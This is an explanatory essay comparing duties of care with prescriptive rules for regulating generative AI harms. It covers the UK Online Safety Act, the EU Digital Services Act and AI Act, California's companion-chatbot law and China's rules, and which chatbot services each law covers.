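# Duties of care and prescriptive rules for harms from generative AI

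## The two kinds of law and where they come from

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. Legislators have two basic tools for curbing the harm it does. A duty of care legally requires a firm to take reasonable or proportionate steps against foreseeable harm but leaves the choice of steps largely to the firm. A prescriptive rule states in advance the specific act, feature, limit or deadline required of the firm. The UK Online Safety Act and the EU Digital Services Act rely mainly on broad duties to assess and reduce risk. Prescriptive laws include those that require a watermark on AI-made images, set a deadline for removing a picture or ban a product outright.

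Under a duty of care, a firm whose chatbot might talk to a child about self-harm has to work out for itself how such a conversation could come about. This includes finding out how many of its users are children, how the model tends to reply to someone in distress, and whether its safeguards weaken in a long conversation. The firm then has to take steps in proportion to the risk, but the law lets it choose which ones, such as retraining the model, keeping under-18s out or bringing in a trained person. A regulator who thinks the firm did too little must show that its steps fell short of what the duty demanded.

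California's law specifies much of what operators must do. Under the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, an operator may not let a companion chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that it is not human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The three-hour reminder is easier to check than a duty to take proportionate steps, because a parent could time it with a clock.

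The drafter of a prescriptive rule must know in advance which step will help, and China's rules for AI companions show how hard that can be. The December 2025 draft required a human to take over the conversation when a user clearly raised self-harm. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, called this logistically complicated and cited the scholar Jeremy Daum's warning that a stranger suddenly joining a seemingly private conversation could make matters worse. The final rules, in effect from 15 July 2026 according to *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026), appear to have dropped the takeover. They require the provider to intervene when it detects a threat to life and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact, according to *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

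### Technology, performance and management

Scholars of regulation draw a finer distinction that helps in reading the statutes. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts regulation by the stage of a firm's work at which the state intervenes. Technology-based regulation applies while the firm acts, and specifies the equipment it must use or the steps it must follow. Performance-based regulation applies to the firm's output, and sets a level of safety or pollution without prescribing how to reach it. Management-based regulation applies at the planning stage. The firm must identify its hazards, write a plan to control them and, under most such laws, carry it out.

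The chatbot's three-hour reminder is a technology-based requirement. A performance standard might require that no more than one in 10,000 test conversations with a simulated child lead the chatbot to encourage self-harm (the figure is invented). A management-based law would require the firm to study what causes such replies and act on its findings. Prescriptive rules are mostly technology-based, although a numerical limit on results is also prescriptive.

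Meat processing is the clearest example of management-based regulation. US inspectors had long checked carcasses by sight and smell, a method known as "poke and sniff", which is poor at detecting microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring each plant to identify the hazards at every stage of processing and the points where it could control them. The plant sets a limit for each point, monitors it, keeps records and corrects any breach. Inspectors review the plant's plan and records and can take samples, but the plant chooses its own limits and methods.

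According to Coglianese and Lazer, which kind suits a problem depends on how easily the government can measure results and how similar and stable the regulated firms are. Performance standards are favoured when results are easy to measure, and technology standards when firms are similar and their technology is settled. The case for management-based regulation is strongest when results are hard to measure and firms differ or change quickly. Chatbots seem to fit this third case, since the harm happens in private conversations and firms often replace their models.

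Coglianese and Lazer argued, though, that firms will probably not implement costly plans unless the regulator can make them take the public goal seriously in their planning and then carry the plans out. Some laws require only the planning. Massachusetts, for example, requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to analyse their use, write a reduction plan and have a state-authorised planner certify it, but it does not require them to follow the plan.

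### Outcome-based in name, management-based in practice

Supporters often describe duties of care as outcome-based, meaning that the law sets the result and leaves the method open. Perrin and Woods (2018) did so in *Reducing harm in social media through a duty of care*, the blog post that set out the idea behind the UK law for general readers. They wrote that the desired outcome is the prevention of harm and that the law need not regulate the steps towards it. On that description, duties of care would be performance-based in Coglianese and Lazer's terms.

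The statutes, by contrast, are mostly management-based laws, of the stronger type that requires firms to act as well as plan. Section 1 of the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* sums up the duties as requirements to "identify, mitigate and manage the risks of harm". Section 9 requires a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk from illegal content, covering matters such as the user base, the algorithms, the features that could spread such content and the business model. The firm must assess the risk again before making any significant change to the service's design or operation. The Act sets no measurable limit on exposure to harm. The Digital Services Act has the same structure for the largest platforms, which must assess listed risks and then mitigate them.

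Some of the Online Safety Act's wording comes closer to requiring a result. Damian Collins, who chaired the parliamentary committee that examined the draft Bill, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry *The Online Safety Act* (2026) that the Act contains a duty to prevent access to illegal content. He thinks Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, interprets firms' obligation to look for such content too narrowly. But he accepted that Parliament did not require perfection and expected firms to have systems in place.

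A firm breaches a performance standard when harm exceeds the limit, however good its paperwork, but it breaches a management-based duty when its assessment or measures are inadequate, even if no one has been hurt. A service can therefore comply fully with a management-based duty while the level of harm stays the same, so anyone judging these laws has to check separately whether firms complied and whether harm fell.

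### From negligence to online services

The phrase "duty of care" comes from the law of negligence, which lets people sue for compensation when someone else's carelessness injures them. A Law Gazette article on claims against social media companies lists the elements: the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and the breach caused foreseeable harm. Perrin and Woods explained that the defendant must have taken sufficient care, which need not be perfect. Negligence law deals with one claimant at a time and only after the harm is done, whereas a regulator can enforce a statutory duty before anyone is injured.

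Britain made that move for workplaces in 1974, in reaction against prescriptive law. Around 1,000 people a year were dying at work and half a million were being injured when the government appointed a committee under Lord Robens, the head of the National Coal Board, in 1970. *Reflections on Robens* (Ashton, 2022) recounts that the committee found "too much law of the wrong type", with nine groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of subordinate rules. New regulations under the main Acts had recently taken five years on average to get from first draft to law, and one had taken fifteen. In five out of six accidents reported under the Factories Act, nobody had broken a specific rule. The rules dealt with machine guards, ventilation and lighting, and largely missed training and the organisation of work. Sirrs notes in *Accidents and Apathy*, a history of the report, that some 8 million workers,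 including those in hospitals and schools, had no statutory protection at all.

Robens proposed a general duty, with codes and guidance replacing much of the detailed regulation. The Trades Union Congress told the committee that it rejected the case for replacing specific requirements with a general duty of care, although it later joined employers in urging the government to legislate. Later critics, whom Sirrs surveys, thought the committee naive about how far employers and workers share an interest in safety. They also warned that self-regulation fails if budget cuts stop the inspectorate from enforcing the law.

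Parliament adopted the approach in the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. Its central sentence requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". East Devon District Council's *Quick Guide Health and safety overview* gives the usual reading of that phrase, which is that the employer weighs the degree of risk against the time, trouble, cost and physical difficulty of reducing it. Most employers must also write down their safety policy. Section 3 extends the duty to members of the public whom the business exposes to risk. Section 6 requires those who design, make, import or supply equipment for use at work to test it. Designers and manufacturers must also research its dangers. The section excludes risks that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

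Lorna Woods, a law professor at the University of Essex, and William Perrin, a former civil servant who had helped create Ofcom, applied the model to the internet. According to the University of Essex's *Tackling online harms*, the charity Carnegie UK Trust published their proposal as a series of blog posts in 2018. They compared social networks to an office, a bar or a theme park, whose owner must keep the place reasonably safe for everyone who enters. Others at the time were comparing social networks to publishers, whom the law holds responsible for each item they print. Woods and Perrin argued that too many different things happen in places like offices and bars for anyone to write a rule for each, and that the 1974 Act still worked in workplaces its drafters would not have recognised.

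Their proposal was closer to a performance standard than the later law was. The *Written evidence submitted by Professor Lorna Woods and William Perrin* to a House of Commons inquiry in October 2018 described a "harm reduction cycle". Each company would measure the harm on its service against a template from the regulator, publish the results with a plan and a forecast, carry out the plan, and measure again. If harm had not fallen, the company would have to plan again, and the regulator might conclude that it had breached its duty. Parliament kept the assessing and planning but did not make compliance depend on a measured fall in harm.

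The government adopted the duty of care in its Online Harms White Paper of April 2019. Woods and Perrin welcomed it as a "systems-based proposal" in Carnegie UK's *Trust Welcomes Online Harms White Paper* (2019). In December, Woods complained in *The Statutory Duty of Care and Fundamental Freedoms* (2019) that it focused too much on removing content on request, under a separate code for each type of content, and too little on the design of services. Sir Jeremy Wright, the minister responsible for the White Paper, told the Lords committee in November 2026 that he had had to choose between a list of dos and don'ts and a duty of care. Woods and Perrin had persuaded him that a list would be out of date almost as soon as he finished it, and he still thought so.

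### The three statutes

The Online Safety Act became law on 26 October 2023, and Ofcom enforces it. It covers services with links to the UK if they are search engines or user-to-user services, where users can encounter content that other users have made or shared. All of them must assess and reduce the risk from illegal content. Those that children are likely to use must also protect children from harmful material, including content that promotes suicide or self-harm (Woodhouse, *The Online Safety Act*, 2026). Under Schedule 13, the maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Woods and Perrin had suggested €20 million or 4% of turnover.

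The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in 2022. It gives every online intermediary some duties and keeps the heaviest for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These large services must assess and mitigate "systemic risks", a term the Act does not define, though it lists the risks it covers. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) groups them under four headings: illegal content, fundamental rights, civic discourse and elections, and harm to minors and public well-being. The European Commission supervises the largest services and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, while national authorities supervise most of the others.

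The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates AI systems and the models they are built on. It bans some practices, sets safety requirements for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and requires providers to mark AI-made content. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess and mitigate systemic risk, which the Act, unlike the Digital Services Act, defines by a model's capabilities. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Hacker and colleagues criticise this threshold for overlooking smaller systems embedded in critical infrastructure. The Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models, and national authorities handle most other systems. As adopted, the Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, and up to €15 million or 3% for most other breaches,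 whichever is higher.

### How real laws mix the two

Each of these statutes combines both kinds of law. The AI Act combines bans and marking rules with risk management. The Online Safety Act imposes broad duties but also requires pornography sites to use "highly effective" age assurance, and in September 2026 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport announced in *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026) that it would legislate for specific protections on devices and platforms against nude images of children. Laws with more specific rules also include broader duties. California's SB 243 sets a three-hour interval for reminders but requires only "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from producing sexual images for minors. China forbids virtual partners for minors and also requires providers to carry out a safety assessment before launch and again at 1 million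 registered or 100,000 monthly users.

Adding specific requirements to a general duty can draw attention away from the duty itself. Woods told the Lords committee that Ofcom's codes had concentrated on two things the Act named explicitly, systems for taking content down and age checks. She had assumed that the regulator would go further without explicit direction from Parliament, but said that she had perhaps been wrong.

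## Choosing between a duty and a rule for a given harm

One statute can contain both duties of care and rules, so a legislator can choose between them for each harm. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analysed the costs of each choice and who bears them. A rule, such as a speed limit of 70 miles an hour, settles what the law requires before anyone acts. A standard, such as a duty of care, leaves much of that to be settled afterwards. If the law requires only that people drive at a reasonable speed, a court decides later whether 80 was reasonable on that road that night.

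A rule usually takes more effort to create, because the lawmaker has to find out in advance what people ought to do. A standard tends to take more effort to use, because everyone who wants to obey it has to work out what it means for them, and a court or regulator has to do similar work each time it judges a case. Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to comply when they can find out what the law requires with little effort or expense, which favours rules.

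The extra cost of writing a rule is justified when the same situation recurs often. Rules tend to be cheaper where similar firms often do similar things, according to *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation* (Decker, 2018), a research review for the UK government. General goals tend to be cheaper where behaviour is rare or varied, since a rule-writer would have to study many situations that never arise. Negligence law is the extreme case, because it covers millions of possible acts with little in common.

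Decker points out that this analysis assumes that someone writing a rule in advance and someone judging a case afterwards would reach the same answer, and that only the cost differs. That assumption looks doubtful for generative AI, because a regulator drafting in advance may not know how a model will fail, while one investigating afterwards may have the record of the conversation.

Kaplow treated the amount of detail in a law as a separate question from its timing. Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, gave an example from financial regulation, comparing three ways to make brokers carry out customers' orders promptly. The first is to require brokers to complete every order for fewer than 10,000 securities within one business day. Compliance is easy to check, but a broker can avoid the rule by bundling small orders together, and some customers would do better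 if the broker took longer. The second is to add definitions and exceptions, which may bring the rule closer to its aim but make it harder to apply and leave new gaps. Black argued that beyond a certain point, making a rule more precise makes it less certain. The third is to require brokers to treat customers fairly, which states the aim but leaves room to argue about what is fair.

### A worked example

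Suppose a regulator spends £3 million writing a rule and the same amount rewriting it every two years, so the rule costs £1.5 million a year. A duty would cost £1 million to set up and last ten years, or £100,000 a year, but the regulator would also spend £150,000 on each case in which it had to establish what the duty required of a particular firm. These figures are invented, and for simplicity the example assumes that cases under the rule cost nothing.

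The rule's fixed costs are £1.4 million a year higher than the duty's. That difference would pay for about nine cases, so the rule is cheaper only if there are more than about nine cases a year. This break-even point depends heavily on how long the rule lasts.

| Time between rewrites | Yearly cost of the rule | Rule is cheaper above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | £0.3 million | about 1 case a year |
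| 2 years | £1.5 million | about 9 cases a year |
| 1 year | £3 million | about 19 cases a year |

These sums leave out what firms spend, which Kaplow counts. If 300 firms each paid a lawyer £5,000 a year to explain what the duty means for them, and needed no such advice under the rule, the duty would cost another £1.5 million a year. The two-year rule would then be cheaper even if the regulator never opened a case.

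### Rules that go out of date

A rule also stops working when it becomes outdated. Suppose safety practice changes every two years and rewriting the rule takes 18 months. If the regulator starts redrafting the day practice changes, it finishes six months before the next change, so the rule fits current practice a quarter of the time. Cutting the drafting time to six months would raise that to three-quarters. If drafting took two years or more, as it did on average for the workplace regulations that the Robens committee examined, the rule would never fit current practice.

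This problem underlies Sir Jeremy Wright's objection that lists of dos and don'ts go out of date almost at once. He raised it in November 2026, just after the Lords Communications and Digital Committee had asked whether the Online Safety Act needed fundamental reform. The committee asked because Ofcom had found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the children's duties took effect. Wright, who said he felt "a sense of parental responsibility" for the Act, replied that online harms multiply all the time, so unchanged exposure might mean that the law was keeping pace. He may be right, but by that reasoning a flat trend could mean either that the Act is working or that it is failing.

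Wright's argument is also stronger against some lists than others. A rule that names a method, such as a particular filter, goes out of date once people learn to get round it, while a rule that bans a result or product can last longer. For example, a well-drafted ban on nudification tools, which make sexualised or naked images of real people from ordinary photographs, would also cover next year's models.

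General duties are most useful against conduct that nobody foresaw. Black gives the example of five traders at Citigroup's London office who built a program to place sell orders for government bonds on several European markets at once. They sold €12.9 billion of bonds within seconds and bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. At least one market had to close. The traders had broken no specific rule, because no rule-writer had imagined the strategy. The Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator, relied on two general principles that required firms to act with due care and manage their risks. It fined Citigroup £4 million and made it give up £9.96 million in profit.

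Firms can also choose badly when a duty leaves the method to them. Decker cites New Zealand's "leaky buildings", where goal-based regulation let builders choose their methods and many adopted cheap ones with little information on how well they would last. AI firms could likewise settle on a cheap safeguard that few people have tested, and a duty would not stop them until a regulator judged the safeguard inadequate.

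Lorna Woods gave the committee a more practical reason to keep the UK's duty. She said that if Parliament announced an entirely new system, firms would have less incentive to comply with the present one, and the new one would take time to put in place.

### Objections to a general duty

A general duty is harder than a detailed rule to enforce against a reluctant firm. The firm has little to dispute when an official says that the rule requires fire doors of a certain size, but an official who says that the firm lacks "a safe system of work" has to get it to accept the regulator's reading of those words. Black uses this contrast to explain why detailed rules work better on sceptical firms. Decker notes that enforcing a duty can also cost more, because the regulator has to investigate each firm's circumstances and needs staff who can judge them.

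Damian Collins and Ofcom have a dispute of this kind over illegal content. According to Collins's evidence to the committee, Ofcom denies that platforms have any obligation to scan for such content proactively. So three years after the Online Safety Act became law, the two sides disagree about whether one of its main obligations exists. According to Collins, Canada's new Safe Social Media Act expressly excludes any obligation to scan proactively, which makes the law clear, although he wants platforms to have that obligation.

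Black concluded, however, that neither principles nor detailed rules will make a soft regulator tough. Canadian securities regulators had detailed rules, and critics still accused them of lax enforcement. A regulator without political support may avoid conflict under either approach, though principles may make this more likely because firms can dispute what the principles mean.

Vague duties also favour firms with large legal departments. Small firms may lack the time and expertise to work out what a general goal requires of them, and Decker found that some sectors had developed a "compliance industry" of consultants to tell them. Even large institutions struggle, and in a PwC survey cited by Black, 30% of financial institutions said that their boards did not fully accept or understand the role of compliance, and that this was a significant hurdle. But complicated rules also favour richer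 firms, because those that can afford good lawyers are better at finding loopholes. A small firm probably does best under a short, simple rule.

Another objection is that platforms facing a vague duty will remove lawful speech to be safe. Suppose a platform thinks each of ten posts has a one in ten chance of being illegal. It earns a few pence from each post and expects to lose £1,000 in fines and legal work for each illegal post it leaves up (the figures are again invented). Leaving a post up therefore costs the platform £100 on average, so it removes all ten, and about nine are lawful. A chatbot provider has a similar reason to make the chatbot refuse every conversation about suicide, including one with a grieving parent.

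Work in other fields gives this reasoning some support, though it does not show how much lawful speech platforms remove. Decker notes that a duty to reduce risk "as far as reasonably practicable" can lead firms to spend far more than the benefits justify, and that uncertainty about what the law allows can deter useful behaviour. A prescriptive rule would not necessarily help, because a short removal deadline backed by a fine gives platforms the same incentive to remove lawful speech and less time to check. Defining the illegal content more precisely, or penalising wrongful removal, would address the problem more directly.

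A vague duty can make some firms too cautious, while firms that are willing to take risks may do too little. Black warned that when firms treat compliance as risk management, they may stop asking what is right and instead ask what they are likely to get away with.

### Starting with a duty and adding rules

A vague duty may become more specific over time. Black observed that this often happens to general principles as people apply them. The rules of AIM, London's junior stock market, did not set the proportion of its shares a company had to offer the public when it joined, but in practice the exchange expected at least 10%. Consultants speed up the process by selling similar compliance systems to many firms. Tough enforcement also speeds it up, because firms that fear punishment for guessing wrong will ask the regulator for detailed rules. If a rule that develops this way is unwritten, newcomers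 may not know about it.

Black favoured a layered design, with general principles supported by detailed rules in particular areas. The rules give certainty where it is most useful, and the principles still apply to firms that exploit gaps between the rules. Decker found that most real systems are mixed in some way, but warned that a mixture can combine the faults of both. Extensive guidance may make firms feel too constrained to use the freedom a duty gives them, and a rule with many exceptions is no longer predictable.

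The financial crisis of 2007–08 damaged confidence in principles-based regulation. Black (2010), in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*, wrote that its reputation had taken "a severe battering", but that detailed rules had not done much better. Her earlier paper had identified a weakness that matters for AI, which is that principles work only if the regulator and the firms already trust each other to a high degree. Principles can strengthen that trust but cannot create it on their own.

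*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to use principles for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, without relying on trust. It recommends that policymakers start mainly with high-level principles, that regulators and outside parties closely monitor how developers comply, and that governments urgently build up their regulators' expertise. Under the proposal, more of the requirements would become specific rules as it becomes clearer which safety practices work, and a few could be rules from the start.

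Their proposal depends on seven assumptions, which they list:

- The risks are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are the best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
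- Developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

Schuett and colleagues accept that heavier use of rules might be better if these assumptions do not hold. Some of the assumptions fail for many everyday harms. For example, a two-person company selling a companion app built on another firm's model may cope badly with legal uncertainty, and the harm in a sexualised image of a classmate can be understood without further research.

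For catastrophic harms, the proposal conflicts with an argument in Decker's review. Some scholars favour setting strict rules in advance against unlikely but very destructive disasters, because the damage could far exceed what a firm could pay, so the threat of a later penalty may not deter it. Schuett and colleagues favour starting with principles, even though frontier AI poses significant risks, because a regulator that does not yet know which precautions work could prescribe the wrong ones. The disagreement is largely about how much regulators know, and the case for requiring a precaution is strong where they already know it works.

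Regulation can also move from rules towards principles, as it did for US nuclear power. According to Decker, a US presidential inquiry into the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant concluded that regulation had created "rule-following automatons". The US regulator made the shift from the 1990s, partly because its detailed requirements had failed to prevent major accidents. Schuett and colleagues point out that nuclear power differs from AI in an important way, because nuclear regulators at first knew more than the industry did.

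### Four questions for sorting harms

The choice depends first on whether the harm is always unlawful. If it is, as with AI-made sexual images of children, a ban puts little lawful speech at risk. Where legality depends on context, a fixed rule will also catch lawful material. For example, a novel, a prevention leaflet and a message urging someone to die may all describe suicide, so someone has to tell them apart.

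The choice also depends on whether anyone outside the firm can observe the harm. A regulator can download an image and test it for a watermark, but it cannot see most private conversations with a chatbot. Where a regulator cannot observe results, management-based regulation suits the problem better than a limit on those results.

The third question is how quickly the methods change, both those people use to cause the harm and those firms use to prevent it. If they change quickly, the law should avoid naming a method. It can still ban a result or a product, or require a result and let firms choose how to achieve it.

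Finally, Kaplow's analysis favours a rule when there are many similar cases, because the lawmaker can decide once what the law requires for all of them. If each case depends on the user's age, state of mind and history with the chatbot, a duty is more suitable, because a rule-writer would have to foresee too many combinations of facts.

The table applies these questions to four harms. The answers are rough judgements, and national laws differ.

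| Harm | Always unlawful? | Visible from outside? | Fast-changing technique? | Similar cases? | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made sexual images of children | Almost always | Often | Yes, but the forbidden result stays the same | Yes | Ban |
| AI-made images without a marking | Only where the law requires marking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rule that sets the result and leaves the method open |
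| Chatbots encouraging self-harm | Depends on context | Rarely | Yes | No | Duty, with a few fixed steps |
| Fraud using cloned voices | The fraud is, but voice cloning is not | Sometimes | Yes | Partly | Duty on providers, alongside the existing ban on fraud |

When the answers conflict, the legislator can divide the problem. Conversations about self-harm, for example, vary too much for a rule to specify every response, but almost every service needs a way to refer a user in danger to a crisis line. The law can require that referral and cover the rest of the conversation with a duty of care.

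## Deciding which AI services the law covers

A duty of care can adapt to new risks only on the services it covers, and the list of those services can go out of date, just as a list of required safeguards can. Parliament settled the Online Safety Act's list in October 2023, less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By November 2026, eight in ten UK children were using AI chatbots, compared with two-thirds of adults, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). Both groups were using them for companionship.

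The Act covers three kinds of service. Part 3 contains the duties on illegal content and children's safety. It applies to user-to-user services and to search services, which let users search more than one website or database. Part 5 covers services that publish pornography and requires them to use age assurance.

The law may cover a chatbot in any of these ways or not at all. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), an explainer for the public, describes a chatbot that the law does not cover. Its users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornographic content.

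### Four services and three gateways

The table applies the gateways to four typical services.

| Service | Gateway | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot inside a social network | User-to-user | Private replies that nobody shares |
| Chatbot that searches the web | Search | Answers it composes without searching |
| Standalone companion chatbot, text only | None | Everything |
| Standalone image generator | Pornography, if it can make such images | Any duty to prevent illegal images |

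Social networks are the easiest case. In its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024), Ofcom explained that a site is a user-to-user service if users can share a chatbot's output with each other or talk to it together in a group chat. The law treats AI-made content that a user shares the same as human-made content, wherever the user made it. This is why Ofcom could investigate X over sexualised images made with X's chatbot, Grok.

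The Act's coverage is less clear when the platform's own chatbot posts the content. The law firm Taylor Wessing argues that the output of an account the provider controls is not user-generated content, so the provider may have no duty to act on it. But the Act also counts content as a user's own if the user made it by applying an automated tool. Whether the Act covers the chatbot's posts may therefore depend largely on whether someone who publicly asks it for an image has "applied" it.

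A chatbot that gives live results from the web is a search service, according to the 2024 letter. The letter's example is a chatbot that answers a health question using advice websites and patient forums. Taylor Wessing doubts that this settles the matter, because a chatbot company may not control the search engine it relies on and might count only as a user of it.

The Act can cover a service without covering all of its answers. In a statement of 3 February, Ofcom (2026) said that Part 3 does not regulate one-to-one exchanges that involve neither searching the internet nor sharing with other users. Suppose a 15-year-old asks a chatbot how to lose weight fast. The duties on search content apply if the chatbot looks up the answer online, but not if it gives the same advice from its training. A firm could therefore reduce its legal exposure by making its chatbot search less often, though this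 would probably also make the answers less accurate.

The Act's coverage of companion chatbots depends on whether users can share characters. Ofcom wrote its 2024 letter partly because users of one platform had built "virtual clones" of dead children, including Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey. A platform that lets users publish such chatbots for others is a user-to-user service, and the Act regulates what those chatbots produce. Taylor Wessing considers Girlfriend GPT in scope because users can share characters, and Replika out of scope because each user talks to a private companion, even though private conversations on the two services could be identical.

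The pornography gateway does little to close this gap, because Part 5 applies to images, video and audio. It requires age checks for a companion that sends explicit pictures but not for one that conducts sexual role-play only in text.

The provider of a standalone image generator that can make pornography must check users' ages, but the Act does not require it to stop an adult from making illegal images. Ofcom was considering whether to investigate xAI over age checks on the standalone version of Grok, but said it was "currently unable to investigate the creation of illegal images" by that service. The person who makes such an image may be committing a crime, and a social network where it later appears has duties to deal with it. If the generator had a public gallery, images shared there would be covered by the duties in Part 3, so a provider can avoid those duties by leaving the gallery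 out.

### What the UK has changed since

Ministers began to close the gap in February 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026) reported a government plan to amend the Crime and Policing Bill to make chatbot providers outside the Act protect users from illegal content. The Bill became law on 29 April, according to Osborne Clarke's legal briefing *Online Safety*.

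Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since the day the Act passed, lets the Secretary of State amend the Online Safety Act by regulations to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services to commit priority offences (the serious crimes listed in the Online Safety Act). The 2026 Act does not itself impose illegal-content duties on AI services, but the regulations can give them the same duties as social networks and search engines. The regulations can also give Ofcom matching powers to demand information and impose fines.

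The definition of an "AI service" covers any internet service with a part that can generate AI content, however little of the service that content makes up. Ministers can exempt particular kinds of service. Under section 249 they must report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026, unless they have laid draft regulations before then.

So as of early December 2026, ministers have the power, but a standalone chatbot gains no new duties until they use it. In *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* on 16 November, the minister for online safety still described the Act's duties as applying to user-to-user and search services (Murray, 2026).

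Ministers could also use the power to settle how intent applies to chatbots. Content is illegal under the Online Safety Act only if it amounts to an offence, and many offences require a guilty state of mind. A person who urges someone to die may intend the result, but it is hard to say what a chatbot intends, or whether its provider or user intended what it wrote. Taylor Wessing points out that the Act allows a bot's output to amount to an offence but does not explain how to establish that state of mind. Until this is settled, a provider could be fully covered by the Act and still argue that its chatbot's worst replies are not illegal content. Section 248 expressly lets ministers rewrite the provision on bots.

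Letting ministers amend an Act by regulations is quick, whereas the Online Safety Act took four and a half years to get from White Paper to statute. But it weakens scrutiny, because Parliament can normally only accept or reject regulations, not amend them. A critic quoted in Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* objected to the use of such wide-ranging powers. Ministers cannot, however, use the power to change the Act's definition of harm.

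The new power also covers only illegal content and crime. It does not extend the separate duties that protect children from lawful but harmful material, such as encouragement of eating disorders. Instead, the government plans specific rules for some harms to children. *Growing up in the online world*, a progress statement published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in June 2026, proposed to bar under-18s from chatbots whose "primary purpose" is to provide sexual relationships. General-purpose chatbots would stay open to children, but users would have to prove they were adults to reach sexually explicit features.

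The government's fuller response in July, also titled *Growing up in the online world* (2026), added mandatory breaks for under-18s. Ministers have yet to decide how long and how frequent the breaks should be. They promised further regulations within a year that would define in detail which chatbots are covered.

In the July response, DSIT also said that the Online Safety Act already covers most of the chatbots that children use most often. Counting services can understate the gap, because Ofcom's February statement shows that a service can be in scope while many of its answers are not. Lorna Woods told the Communications and Digital Committee in November that the Act could never have been a complete solution, because it covers "a particular segment of the market".

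### The EU's size test

The Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million average monthly users, about a tenth of the EU's population, applies only to online platforms and search engines. Services publish their user numbers every six months, and the European Commission then decides which to designate.

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. It was the first AI chatbot on the list, according to *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026), an AFP report in New Vision. The Commission added Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms the same day, bringing the total to 28, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*.

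The extra duties start four months after the Commission notifies the provider. If the Commission notified OpenAI on the day of the announcement, they begin at the end of December 2026, when OpenAI's first assessment of systemic risks is also due.

This timetable means that a fast-growing service can be very large for a long time before the duties apply. Suppose a search chatbot passes 45 million users in January. Its average for February to July appears in August, the Commission designates it at the end of October, and the duties start at the end of February, about thirteen months after it crossed the line. (The dates are invented, and the Commission could take longer.)

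The Digital Services Act's systemic-risk duties do not cover a search chatbot with 40 million users, because it is too small, and they may not cover a standalone companion chatbot of any size. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores its users' information and spreads it to the public. A private conversation is not spread to the public, and a companion that never searches the web is not a search engine. The same reasoning applies to an image generator with no public gallery. The AI Act's requirements, such as marking, can still apply to these services, but they do not include the Digital Services Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risk.

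### Drawing the line by computing power

The AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations applies to the computation used to train a model, not to the number of people who use it. For a language model, a common estimate of this computation is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it trains on). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it needs 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> and crosses the threshold.

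A threshold based on training computation is useful because developers can estimate the computation before training begins, when nobody yet knows how many users the model will have or what it will be able to do. But computation is only a proxy for danger, and better methods achieve the same ability with fewer operations. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year (an invented rate), matching a model that needs 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations today would take only 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> in two years, half the threshold. A developer can also train a small model to imitate a large one, or improve a model's abilities without more training by letting it reason for longer when it answers.

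The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model equally capable, and it can change the threshold without a new Act. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The threshold is therefore a default that either side can contest, which makes it less certain than it looks but harder to evade.

The threshold matters less for everyday harms. A nudification tool can run on a model far too small to reach it, and if a companion app uses another company's large model, the systemic-risk duties apply to the company that made the model.

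### Drawing the line by function

A law can define a service by what it does. California's SB 243 covers systems that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. The British proposal on sexual chatbots would instead apply a test based on the service's primary purpose.

A purpose test is easier to avoid than a capability test, because a firm can market a companion chatbot as a storytelling game. The British plan reduces this problem by also restricting explicit features on general-purpose chatbots. A capability test can cover more products than the drafter meant. As general-purpose chatbots get better at remembering users and sounding sympathetic, more of them become capable of companionship, even if their makers didn't intend it.

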